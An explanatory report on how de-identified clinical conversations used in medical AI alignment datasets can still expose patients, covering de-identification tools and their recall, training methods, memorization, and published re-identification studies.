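# Privacy risks of building alignment datasets from de-identified clinical dialogue

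## What the datasets contain and where privacy can fail

Clinical dialogue consists of recorded, transcribed or written exchanges between patients and clinicians or medical chatbots. Developers of medical AI systems use it to build alignment datasets, which are collections of example answers or human judgements about answers. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of general text, developers use these datasets to shape how it responds. Because the conversations contain health information, developers normally remove names and other identifying details before training. However, some information about the patients remains in the text and can reach outsiders through the dataset or the trained model.

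### Where the conversations come from

Ambient scribes are programs that record a visit and write the clinical note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes how speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript that labels who spoke, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, which a clinician may correct. One of the four Indian organisations interviewed for the study stores both the generated output and the clinician's edited version to improve its models, subject to customer agreements and privacy constraints. Together, the two versions are nearly a finished training example, because the edit shows which wording the clinician preferred. The recordings also capture people other than the patient, such as the relatives who routinely speak for patients in Indian consultations. In the United States, patients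 have already sued over recorded visits.

Patient portals, the messaging services attached to electronic health records, supply large amounts of written dialogue. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) began with 610,000 portal messages from one American academic hospital and paired patients' messages with clinicians' replies. This produced 146,000 short conversations from 10,105 patients, or about fourteen per patient. Message datasets can also contain medical records, and here each conversation came with a summary of the patient's chart. The de-identified sample chart in the paper gives a five-year age band, a gender, fifteen entries from a problem list, eight diagnoses from the past year and six prescriptions.

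Therapy sessions are longer and more intimate. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, used 420 transcripts of real sessions, averaging about 180 turns. Of these, 318 came from 45 people, an average of about seven hour-long sessions each. The researchers transcribed the audio on their own machines and removed identifiers with Presidio, Microsoft's automated tool. They used the transcripts to assess therapists, not to train a therapy model, though they cite other work that turns similar assessments into training rewards.

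Medical chatbots produce transcripts whenever people use them. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) lists one symptom checker, inside a Fitbit app, that had 13,917 participants.

Public datasets are a poor substitute for recordings of real consultations. Of the thirteen datasets Jaiswal and colleagues surveyed, seven were simulated, four came from web forums and one had no stated origin. The only one from real clinical encounters, a set of 162 psychiatric recordings, was not public. Developers who want real consultations have to get them from a hospital, a scribe company or a data vendor.

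### How much real dialogue helps

General-purpose models do not write as clinicians do. In the comparison by Seegmiller and colleagues, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 30% asked about medication, compared with 2% and 5% of replies from models without special training. After training on 144,000 real exchanges, both figures were 2%. They rose to 29% and 20% only when the researchers trained models on pairs of better and worse replies built around themes such as question-asking. One likely reason the real exchanges did not help is that they came from ordinary working days, while many of the clinicians' replies in the comparison came from staff whom the researchers had prompted to cover each theme.

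Simulation is the main alternative to real clinical dialogue. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) introduced AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses, in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*. They trained it partly on real transcripts, but these were noisy and covered too few conditions, so they added conversations in which the model played both doctor and patient. Liévin and colleagues went further in August 2026 and trained an agent through encounters with simulated patients, using 57,000 generated scenarios. Diagnostic accuracy with deliberately difficult simulated patients rose from 81% to 88%, and clinicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 side-by-side comparisons. These results weaken the claim that a good medical assistant needs real conversations. Simulation can still involve patient data,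 however, since some of the other simulators that Liévin and colleagues review draw on real health records.

### Two documented cases

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful procedure. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice chatted with the diagnostic AI, AMIE, before an urgent care appointment. The hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, held the transcripts in its secure cloud storage. A hospital team member removed all protected health information by hand to meet Safe Harbor, a United States standard that lists eighteen kinds of identifier to remove. Another member of the study team then audited every transcript before the files went to Google. The stated purpose was analysis, and the AMIE version in the study had no medical fine-tuning.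 The study therefore shows how a hospital can prepare dialogue for a developer, but it is not an example of training on that dialogue.

In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used portal messages and replies from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering 98,808 patients and 2,974 providers. Software replaced patients' names, providers' names and telephone numbers with tags, and 499,286 message-reply pairs remained after cleaning. Two people can read 100 conversations, but not a dataset of this size. The team trained LLaMA-65B, a model whose parameters Meta had released, on those pairs in three complete passes.

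The sample messages in their paper, which a physician had rephrased, show what medical details can remain alongside the tags. One writer is trying to conceive and has learned from a genetic test that they carry hemochromatosis, an inherited iron disorder. Another reports a mother's overnight hospital stay for a fast heart rate and names her three new drugs. The tags hide the hospital and the date but leave the family's medical details readable.

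Four physicians rated the trained model's replies to ten questions for empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness. They found that it wrote more like a primary care doctor than ChatGPT did, and they described ChatGPT's style as robot-like, but they gave ChatGPT higher scores overall. The evaluation did not measure whether the model leaked its training messages.

### What removal takes out

A direct identifier, such as a name or record number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, occupation or district, identifies someone only in combination with other details. De-identification removes or replaces listed identifiers until a record meets a legal or technical standard. Some risk of re-identification remains, meaning that someone may still work out whom the record describes. European and British law set a stricter test, under which data is anonymous only if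 nobody can identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A de-identified transcript can therefore fail to qualify as anonymous.

Researchers measure removal by recall, the share of the identifiers in a text that a person or program finds. At 99% recall, a collection that had 100,000 identifiers still contains 1,000 of them. Brodeur and colleagues do not report recall in their account of the manual procedure. Recall also counts only the identifiers that the standard requires removing, so a text with perfect recall can still contain revealing quasi-identifiers.

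In an invented exchange, Ruth Calloway writes to her clinic: "This is Ruth Calloway, chart number 40218. My hands have swollen up again since the ferry fire. I'm still the only farrier on the island and I can't grip a hammer. My brother's lupus started like this." Dan Osei, a nurse practitioner, answers: "Hi Ruth, I'm sorry the swelling is back. Are your hands stiff for more than an hour in the morning? With your brother's lupus in mind, I'd like to order an antibody test this week."

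Software that looks for names and record numbers would change Ruth's opening to "This is NAME, chart number NUMBER" and Dan's greeting to "Hi NAME". It would leave in the fire, the trade, the island and the illness of the brother, who never wrote to the clinic.

### From conversation to training data

Developers can use this exchange in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a chosen response to a given prompt. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the main model to write responses that score highly. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the version it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without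 a separate reward model.

| Training form | Patient's words | Clinician's words | Model's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT example | Ruth's message, as the prompt | Dan's reply, as the text to reproduce | None |
| Preference pair | Ruth's message, as the prompt | Dan's reply, marked as better | "Swollen hands have many causes. Rest them and see a doctor if it continues," marked as worse |
| Reinforcement-learning prompt | Ruth's message, as the prompt | None | A new reply, which the reward model scores |

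The mathematics shows where the pressure to reproduce text falls. For one example, when developers train on the response alone, the SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(reply | message)

where P(reply | message) is the probability that the model gives to the reply after reading the message. Training raises the probability of Dan's words. Ruth's message is only the condition, but Dan repeats part of it, and so the swelling and the brother's lupus fall inside the text that the model learns to produce.

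DPO compares two replies:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

Here r(reply) is the logarithm of a ratio, the reply's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. The clinician's reply can be the worse one. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes pairs in which the doctor's original reply is rejected and a more soothing rewrite is preferred. Training on such pairs pushes the model away from the doctor's wording, but the rewrite may keep the same facts about the patient.

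A model can also be trained to produce patients' own words. The 2024 version of AMIE learned from 89,027 transcripts of in-person visits, part of a licensed, de-identified set of 98,919. Tu and colleagues trained it to predict the next turn of either the doctor or the patient, using about three turns of each from every conversation. For patient turns, the prompt could include demographics, the reason for the visit and the type of diagnosis. A model trained this way could learn to write Ruth's sentence about being the only farrier on the island, given a few facts about her.

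### Exposure through the dataset

A dataset can expose patients before anyone trains a model on it, because people must read the conversations to judge them. In the Boston study, a physician watched each chat live over a shared screen, the patient's own clinician received the transcript, and three physicians later rated each conversation. Seegmiller and colleagues paid four nurses to write ideal replies to 300 real messages with the patients' charts attached. These readers were clinicians, but a developer that hires a labelling contractor gives similar access to people outside the health system. Any of them who knew Ruth's island would recognise her at once, even without her name.

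Copying the transcripts adds further risk because each server that holds them could be breached, and a sale or licence passes them to organisations that the patient never dealt with. Google got the AMIE training transcripts from a dialogue research organisation that had collected them over ten years. Access controls can reduce this risk. Seegmiller and colleagues, for example, kept real messages on a secure server and sent commercial models only messages that were partly synthetic. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, fewer than half of the patients felt that the system would keep their information confidential, although all had signed a consent form and a privacy authorisation.

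### Exposure through the trained model

Exposure through a model usually takes three steps:

1. Identifying content survives de-identification, as Ruth's trade and the ferry fire did.
2. The model retains that content and emits it. Memorization is a model's retention of particular training examples, and extraction is getting the model to output what it has memorized.
3. Someone connects the output to a person. In a linkage attack, they match its details to a second source that carries names. A local business directory would be enough to find the island's only farrier.

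A patient is exposed this way only if all three steps occur. Details left in a transcript do no harm through a model that never repeats them, and a memorized sentence of generic advice, such as to drink more water, doesn't identify anyone. Multiplying average rates for the three steps would give a misleading estimate of the risk, because one unusual detail can both slip past a removal tool and make the final match easy. The risk is therefore concentrated among patients with unusual lives or illnesses. No known study has followed de-identified clinical dialogue through all three steps, and the evidence for each step comes largely from other kinds of text.

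Membership inference is a more direct attack, in which someone who already holds a record, or something close to it, judges from the model's behaviour whether that record was in the training data. Researchers often report the success of such attacks as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.6 means the attack ranks the pair correctly 60 times in 100. These attacks can expose private information even if the model never outputs a private sentence. Everyone in the therapy trials that Pillai and colleagues drew on had a diagnosis involving psychosis, so for a model trained on those transcripts, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal that the person had such a diagnosis.

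## How identifiers are removed from conversations, and what remains

In the United States, a hospital that wants to share clinical dialogue as de-identified data can follow either of two methods. Both come from the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Safe Harbor, which the Boston hospital used before it sent transcripts to Google, is a checklist of eighteen kinds of identifier:

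- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year (including ages over 89)
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and full-face photographs
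- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must remove identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient.

Expert Determination replaces the checklist with the judgement of a person with suitable statistical training, who must find that the risk of identification is very small and document the analysis. The expert considers whether an expected recipient could identify a person from the text alone or by combining it with other information reasonably available to the recipient. The rule gives no number for "very small".

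Safe Harbor clearly requires the hospital to remove Ruth Calloway's name and chart number. The last item on its list covers unique characteristics, which arguably includes her being the only farrier on the island, but few programs search for such details. An expert could decide that this detail must be removed.

### From recording to text

Software can search written messages for identifiers directly, but recordings must be transcribed first. *Audio De-identification* (Cohn, Laish and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that later systems still use. Speech-recognition software writes a transcript and logs the time of each word. A second program marks the identifiers in the transcript, and a third silences the matching moments in the audio. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical care, uses the same steps to cover spoken names and places with beeps or silence. Developers who need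 only the words can leave out the audio, as Pillai and colleagues did with their therapy sessions after transcribing them with Whisper, a speech recogniser.

Transcription errors can cause identifiers to be missed. Cohn and colleagues traced 45% of the 336 identifiers their system missed to speech recognition and 50% to the program that marks identifiers. Their speech recogniser got roughly four words in ten wrong. Current software does far better, but unusual surnames are still easy to get wrong. If the software writes "call away" for Calloway, the marking program has no name to detect. Few readers could use the garbled surname in the transcript, but the real one remains in the audio with no beep over it.

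### How software finds identifiers

Programs find identifiers in three main ways. Rules match fixed patterns, such as the digits of a telephone number, or check words against lists of names and places. A tagger is a fairly small language model trained to label each word, using text in which people marked the identifiers. Many taggers for medical text were trained on i2b2, a set of hospital records that researchers annotated for competitions in 2006 and 2014. A large language model can find identifiers from written instructions alone.

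*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared these techniques on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The table gives recall and precision (the share of removed items that were identifiers).

| System | Technique | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Rules | 57% | 96% |
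| spaCy with patterns | General-purpose tagger and rules | 77% | 34% |
| TiDE | Tagger and rules for medical text | 76% | about 80% |
| OpenMed PII | Tagger for personal information | 80% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model | 96% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Large language model | 98% | 70% |

The comparison puts TiDE at a disadvantage because TiDE normally also matches the text against a list of each patient's real details. Palacios and colleagues withheld that list because the other systems had no equivalent. On a second set of 49 notes from the same hospital, however, TiDE found about 97% of identifiers with or without the list.

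Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the cancer notes, so the overall figures mostly reflect how well each system finds dates. TiDE found every medical record number but fewer than half of the telephone numbers, many of which were pager codes and internal extensions. Accuracy, the share of all words that a system classifies correctly, is even less informative because most words identify nobody. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on language models for this task, includes a study of discharge summaries in which GPT-4 had 99% accuracy but 83% recall. The survey also lists two studies that tested GPT-4 on versions of the i2b2 data without giving it examples, and they report accuracies of 41% and 99%. Differences in prompts and scoring can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

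Combining detection methods finds more identifiers. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested his free toolkit on intensive-care nursing notes with fictional details in place of the real ones. On the development notes, pattern matching alone found 26% of the identifiers, a clinical tagger 87%, and a language model small enough to run on one graphics card 96%. The tagger and the language model together found 98.7%, mainly because the tagger caught place names. On held-out test notes, the full combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but nearly half of what it removed was ordinary text. Having the language model check its own findings was a poor remedy because it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

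### Why conversations are harder than notes

Most of these results come from clinicians' notes, and they do not carry over directly to speech. A tagger tuned for medical notes found 37% of the identifiers when Cohn and colleagues ran it on transcripts of telephone conversations. People had typed the transcripts, so speech recognition errors did not cause the misses. A tagger trained on similar telephone calls found up to 88%. Another, trained on conversations between doctors and patients, found only 18%, probably because its training data contained few of the places and organisations that came up in the calls.

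Suppose Ruth phones the clinic instead of writing. She says "it's Ruthie", spells her surname while the receptionist repeats each letter, and mentions that "our Denny" has lupus. The transcript splits her surname into single letters across several turns. Neither nickname is in her record, so a program that searches for the names in the record would miss both. She might also talk about the ferry fire, which would identify her to anyone who was there.

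In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to measure such problems. They had a language model write 147 conversations, including medical history interviews, therapy sessions and emergency calls, and then corrected them by hand. They translated the conversations into ten more languages, moving each scene to a suitable city. To imitate recordings, they turned the text into synthetic speech and had Whisper transcribe it. In one sample, a man reports a stolen passport, and the transcript gives its number as a string of words beginning "one nine fr". It also merges his answer and the police officer's next question into one turn.

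Annotators marked nineteen kinds of detail, several of which Safe Harbor does not list. The English medical history interviews contain 454 names, 314 mentions of relatives or other relationships, and 182 mentions of occupation or status. Under this scheme, an annotator would mark Ruth's trade and the word "brother". The ferry fire might go unmarked, because Roller and colleagues found indirect clues too ambiguous to mark consistently and covered them only in part.

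They then trained a tagger on the dataset and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Averaged over the eleven languages, it scored 89 on written dialogue, and a version for speech scored 86 on the Whisper transcripts. On ten real telephone calls between friends and relatives, the scores were 74 and 73. Much of the drop came from giving identifiers the wrong label, which matters little if the aim is to remove them. When the researchers ignored the labels, the scores on the calls were 85 and 84, compared with 91 on the written dialogues. The calls are the closest of the three tests to real clinical speech, but there were only ten, in English and German, and none was medical. F1 also combines missed identifiers with false alarms, so we can't tell from it how many names remained.

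Longer documents are also harder to de-identify. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that the F1 of three systems fell by between 5% and 25% as documents grew longer. They tested letters and discharge summaries, but therapy transcripts of 180 turns are also long and may pose the same difficulty.

Relatives' details can also spread from the transcript into the clinical note that an ambient scribe writes. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (2026), Chim and colleagues inserted private information about relatives and other third parties into transcripts of medical visits, then had six language models write the notes. All six models included some of that information. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them, and models sometimes included a detail that they had correctly classed as inappropriate to share. A separate editing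 step reduced the leaks further, but only when its instructions defined privacy for that setting. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, are now old, so current rates may differ. Developers who train on pairs of transcripts and notes need to remove these details from both.

### What the voice gives away

A voice can identify a speaker even after software silences every name. In *AegisVox*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to change both the voice and the identifying words. They used 390 public recordings (64 hours) of simulated consultations and other conversations without real patients. GPT-5.4 listed the identifiers in each recording and invented a replacement for each one, to be used throughout the conversation. Other software gave every speaker a new voice, then generated new speech for the turns that contained replacements.

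The researchers compared two speech generators on 601 planned replacements. F5-TTS produced the new word in 89% of cases and VoiceCraft in 75%. The checking software still detected the original identifier in 4.7% of cases with F5-TTS and 3.5% with VoiceCraft, and for many others the check was inconclusive. Sometimes the recording contained both words, as when a patient's name was changed from Doris to Nina but the next words still addressed her as Doris. These percentages cover only the identifiers that GPT-5.4 had found, since nobody had marked all the identifiers in the recordings.

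Singh and colleagues tested the altered voices by using a speaker-matching program to compare them with original speech. They report the equal error rate, which is the program's error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. The rate was about 37% for the altered conversations, while guessing would give 50%, so some trace of the original speaker remained. In the stretches with replaced words, F5-TTS was better than VoiceCraft at replacing names but left the speaker easier to match, with an equal error rate 11 percentage points lower. An attacker who trained a program on converted voices might do better than this test suggests.

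The conversion also made the medical content harder to recover. Fresh transcripts of the original audio preserved 97% of the clinical facts on the researchers' list, compared with 78% after voice conversion alone. Language models judged whether the facts were preserved. Some of the loss may come from speech recognition making more errors on artificial voices. Developers who need only text can avoid the problem by deleting the audio once they have checked the transcripts.

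### New hospitals and incomplete answer keys

A detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a tagger trained on i2b2 found 39% of the names in intensive-care nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. The comparison may favor the dictionary tools, because one of them, deid, was developed on the same notes. Even so, a tagger that misses about three in five names would be inadequate on its own.

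Taggers trained to find identifiers in one hospital's notes have particular trouble with hospital and place names in another's. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a tagger on Stanford notes. It found 79% of hospital names in 1,381 other Stanford notes, but only 39% in the i2b2 notes, which came from outside Stanford. Place names were hard to find even in notes from the same hospital, and none of the four large language models in the study found more than 66% of them. Dialogue from a small clinic is likely to contain many such names, because patients mention the pharmacy, the school and the road where they fell.

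Researchers calculate recall against an answer key of identifiers that people have marked, and people miss some too. The language models in the study by Palacios and colleagues removed 414 details that the annotators had left unmarked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, including hospital abbreviations and building names, and judged them all to be identifiers. The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, adding 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Claude Sonnet 4.6's measured recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%, although its output was no worse. The effect across all 100 notes would be smaller, because the team had picked the worst cases.

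Recall on the corrected notes rose to 98% when the instructions listed the kinds of local terms to look for. Palacios and colleagues wrote those instructions after studying errors in the same set of notes, so another hospital would need to write its own list and might gain less.

### Whose identifiers survive

De-identification misses more identifiers for some groups of patients than for others. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained several taggers on discharge summaries containing American names, addresses and telephone numbers, then tested them on similar summaries filled with identifiers typical of other languages. A tagger based on BERT, a widely used small language model, found 99% of the American identifiers but only 83% of the French, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi, 77% of the Spanish and 75% of the Bengali. A Bengali identifier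 was therefore 25 times as likely as an American one to remain in the text.

The gap is fairly easy to close. The same tagger found at least 99.5% of identifiers in each language group after training on identifiers from all of them. It did nearly as well on most groups that the researchers left out of training, so some variety seems to help even with unfamiliar names. Llama-70B, a much larger model, found at least 95% in every group without retraining, but it removed more ordinary text and was about 200 times slower. Recall for men's and women's names generally differed by less than five percentage points. Software generated all of these identifiers, so the results show how taggers handle types of name, but real patients may differ in other ways.

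Speech recognition may widen the gap for recorded conversations. *Off the Record*, a report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, warns that AI scribes transcribe patients with non-English accents less accurately. A patient with an unfamiliar name and an unfamiliar accent could face two sources of error, though none of these studies measured them together.

### Medical details that software removes by mistake

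Aggressive removal protects patients but damages the training data. Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 items that each of several systems had wrongly removed, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each loss changed the clinical meaning. On discharge summaries, the meaning changed in 50% of cases for Llama 3.3, 53% for a clinical version of BERT and 89% for a tool called Deidentify. On rheumatology referral letters, it changed in 3% to 18% of cases. Physicians rated most of the changes as serious.

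These figures are shares of the mistakes, and much of each document survived intact. By the researchers' own automated measure, about 95% of the referral letters' content kept its clinical meaning. The losses still matter for an alignment dataset because a model trained to reproduce clinicians' replies would also learn from replies that are missing a drug or test result.

### Leftovers, and how surrogates hide them

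Recall describes single identifiers, while a patient cares whether any identifier remains. Suppose that each conversation contains five identifiers and that software finds each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

If each conversation contains five identifiers and each is removed independently with 99% recall, about 4.9% of conversations would keep at least one identifier. At 95% recall, the figure would be 22.6%. The risk to a patient also grows with the number of conversations they have. The portal dataset that Seegmiller and colleagues built has about fourteen per patient, which would mean 70 identifiers. At 99% recall, the chance that at least one of those remains is about 50%.

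Real errors are not independent. A program that misses "Ruthie" once will probably miss it every time, so the same number of missed identifiers would be concentrated among fewer patients. A surviving date also reveals much less than a surviving surname.

How easily a reader can recognize an identifier that the software missed depends on how the software treats the ones it finds. One option is to replace each with a tag. *MedRealMM* (2026), a dataset of Chinese online consultations, does this in both patients' and doctors' messages, with tags for names, telephone numbers, hospitals and dates. Tags are easy to check, but they make any missed name conspicuous, because a reader can tell that any name not replaced by a tag is real.

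The alternative is to insert surrogates, which are realistic but false details. Posada and colleagues gave patients and doctors plausible new names and replaced record numbers with others of the same format. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the intervals between events stayed correct. If the software misses a real name, readers have no simple way to tell it from the many false ones around it, which researchers call hiding in plain sight.

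Carrell and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by asking readers to look for real identifiers that the software had missed. The readers, two from inside the institutions that had supplied the documents and two from outside, found only about a quarter of them, and more than half of their guesses were wrong. If the same rate held in the five-identifier example, readers would spot a real identifier in about 1.2% of conversations. This is a rough estimate at best, because dialogue offers more clues than the clinical documents used in the test. A clinician who greets a patient as "Nina" and then says "So, Doris" reveals that one of the names is false. Surrogates also don't hide details that the software never treats as identifiers, such as Ruth's trade.

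### Checking the result

People can check every record in a small dataset. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), two medical students and a physician de-identified 163 pairs of portal messages by hand. An older study that Zambare and colleagues cite reported that de-identifying one clinical note took about 87 seconds. At that pace, the 499,286 message pairs that Liu and colleagues used for training would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, although many messages are shorter than notes.

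Larger datasets have to be checked by sampling. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers publish how they drew the sample, have two people review it, classify the errors, and give confidence bounds on the result. It also asks developers to state what they regard as identifying in context, such as a rare disease. Without that statement, an auditor working from a list of names and numbers could find no identifiers in Ruth's message.

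A strong claim about recall requires a fairly large sample. If reviewers read whole conversations containing 299 identifiers and find that the software missed none, they can be 95% confident that recall is at least 99%, again assuming independent errors. That takes about 60 conversations with five identifiers each. Showing recall of at least 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 600. Reviewers also need enough conversations from each group of patients, since the software could pass on a sample of mostly familiar names while missing a quarter of Bengali names.

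## How a de-identified medical text is traced to a person

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names but with each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which listed the same three details with each voter's name. Only one voter matched the record of William Weld, the state's governor, so she could tell which medical history was his. In 2000, Sweeney estimated that these three details are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States.

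Linkage attacks like this one work only when few people share the combination of details in the record. Safe Harbor makes them harder by removing full birth dates and at least the last two digits of each postcode. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces Safe Harbor's design partly to Sweeney's findings.

Conversations are harder to link than tables because they have no columns. Ruth Calloway's de-identified message has no field for her occupation or her district. A person could read the message and work out where to look for her. A language model can do the same for half a million messages, which is too many for any person to work through.

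### Predicting the missing details

Jiang and colleagues tested this approach on 222,949 clinical notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital. They removed identifiers with Philter, a free tool built mainly on rules. They then trained separate copies of a 110-million-parameter BERT to predict six details from the remaining text:

- the patient's sex
- the patient's borough, or "other" for people outside the city's five boroughs
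- whether the patient's home area had an income above or below the median
- whether the patient had public or private insurance
- the year of the note
- the month of the note

The researchers trained each copy of the model on notes for which they knew the answer, then tested it on patients whose notes it had never seen. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It was much less accurate at predicting the month, but still did better than guessing.

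The researchers explain causally why such predictions work. A person's identity, meaning broadly who they are and how they live, affects their postcode, illnesses and hobbies. De-identification removes the postcode but leaves the illnesses and hobbies, which still correlate with the postcode. In their example, a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage is probably an adult woman from a wealthy area. They conclude that nobody can fully de-identify a clinical note and keep it useful, because the medical content carries information about identity.

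This argument shows that a connection exists, but the connection could be too weak to matter. To measure its strength, Jiang and colleagues compared how well a model predicts a patient's borough from different texts. The AUC (out of 100) was 58.57 from the diagnosis alone, 78.35 from the de-identified note and 82.78 from the note with its identifiers. The de-identified note is therefore a fairly strong clue to where a patient lives, though the diagnosis alone is a weak one.

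De-identification lowered the score by only 4.43 points, and the researchers infer that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that de-identification leaves in place. The borough test can't support that conclusion, because a patient's name identifies her immediately but is little help in predicting her borough. Place names that Philter missed may also account for some of the remaining score of 78.35.

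### From a borough to a name

Inferring an attribute is much easier than naming a person. An attacker who correctly infers that a note describes a woman in Brooklyn still has more than a million candidates. To get from attributes to a name, Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who looks up the predicted details in a database of patients, collects everyone who matches, and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is

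P(re-identified) = P(group contains the patient) × P(picking the patient from the group)

The second factor is 1 divided by the size of the group. If 34% of the groups contain the right patient and each group has 100 people, the chance is 0.34 × 1/100, or 0.34%. The attacker can raise one factor by lowering the other. For example, accepting both Brooklyn and Queens as the borough makes the group more likely to contain the patient but also makes it larger. The researchers tried all 5,760 combinations of how many values to accept for each of the six details.

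The best combination gave a 0.34% chance of naming the patient. An attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common value of each detail would have had a chance of at most 0.0091%, so reading the notes made success about 37 times as likely. Even so, the attacker would name the wrong person in about 293 of every 294 attempts and could not tell from a random pick which attempt was right.

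Several assumptions make the 0.34% figure higher than most attackers could achieve. The simulated attacker has a complete database of the patient population, including the month of each note and each patient's type of insurance. Voter lists don't contain this information, so a real attacker would need records from the hospital, an insurer or a data breach. Anyone with those records already knows a good deal about the patients' health, although the notes may reveal more. The attacker also needs notes with known answers for training, though the models did better than guessing after only 1,000 of them. Finally, the figure comes from the best combination.

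Other assumptions make the figure too low. A real attacker would not pick at random, because the note may mention a job or a family event that rules out most of the group. The six details are coarse and leave out age, which notes often mention. BERT, released in 2018, is tiny by current standards. The formula also treats the six predictions as independent. If the models tend to fail on the same notes, the group will contain the patient more often than the formula implies.

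Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to the 278 million people in American cities and estimate that more than 800,000 patients are exposed. An attacker would need a similar database for every hospital to reach that number. Matching the same six details against one national list would produce far larger groups and a far lower success rate.

### Matching notes to patient profiles

A second New York study found a much higher rate with a different kind of database. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used the records of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine. They trained one network to turn a de-identified note into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a patient's profile, so that a note and its patient's profile would get similar lists. Given a new note, the system searched several thousand profiles and chose the one whose list was most similar to the note's.

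The strongest of the three de-identification tools the researchers tested was a version of ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text. Even after this tool masked more than 20% of the text, the re-identification system matched 9% of notes to the right patient.

To do this, the system needed very detailed candidate records, each with up to fourteen fields, including the medical record number, birth date, street address, postcode and date of the note. The notes were also unusually revealing, because the researchers had chosen, for each patient, one that contained many of these fields near the beginning. In an early version, they used shorter passages from the first note on file for each patient, and the system matched only 5%.

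About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. For example, one patient was the only person in the database with a particular combination of age, sex and city of origin. Identifiers the tools missed may explain many of the other matches. The 9% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about notes from which every listed identifier has been removed.

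DIRI is most useful to a hospital that wants to test its own data before sharing it. The hospital already has the profiles, and it could increase the masking until DIRI matched, say, fewer than 1% of notes. A stranger who obtained the notes would rarely have the profiles.

Both studies used clinical notes, which mostly record what a clinician considers relevant. Patients in conversation also talk about work, neighbours and local events, so dialogue could be easier to trace than notes, but neither study measured this.

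### Filling in the blanks

Attackers can also try to restore the masked details directly. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried this on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which are not medical texts. Their program searches a library of background documents for passages related to a masked detail, and a language model then fills in the blank. Each answer goes back into the text and can help the model fill in the next blank. Because an early mistake can also mislead the model later, they ran the program in several orders and combined the answers by a weighted vote.

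In one test, the library contained reports and summaries like those an attacker might find online. A standard model that worked through each judgment from top to bottom restored 10.5% of the details exactly. Voting raised this to 14.5%, and a version of the model that reasons before it answers, also with voting, reached 15.3%. When the library also contained the original judgments, the three figures rose to 44.7%, 48.7% and 57.2%.

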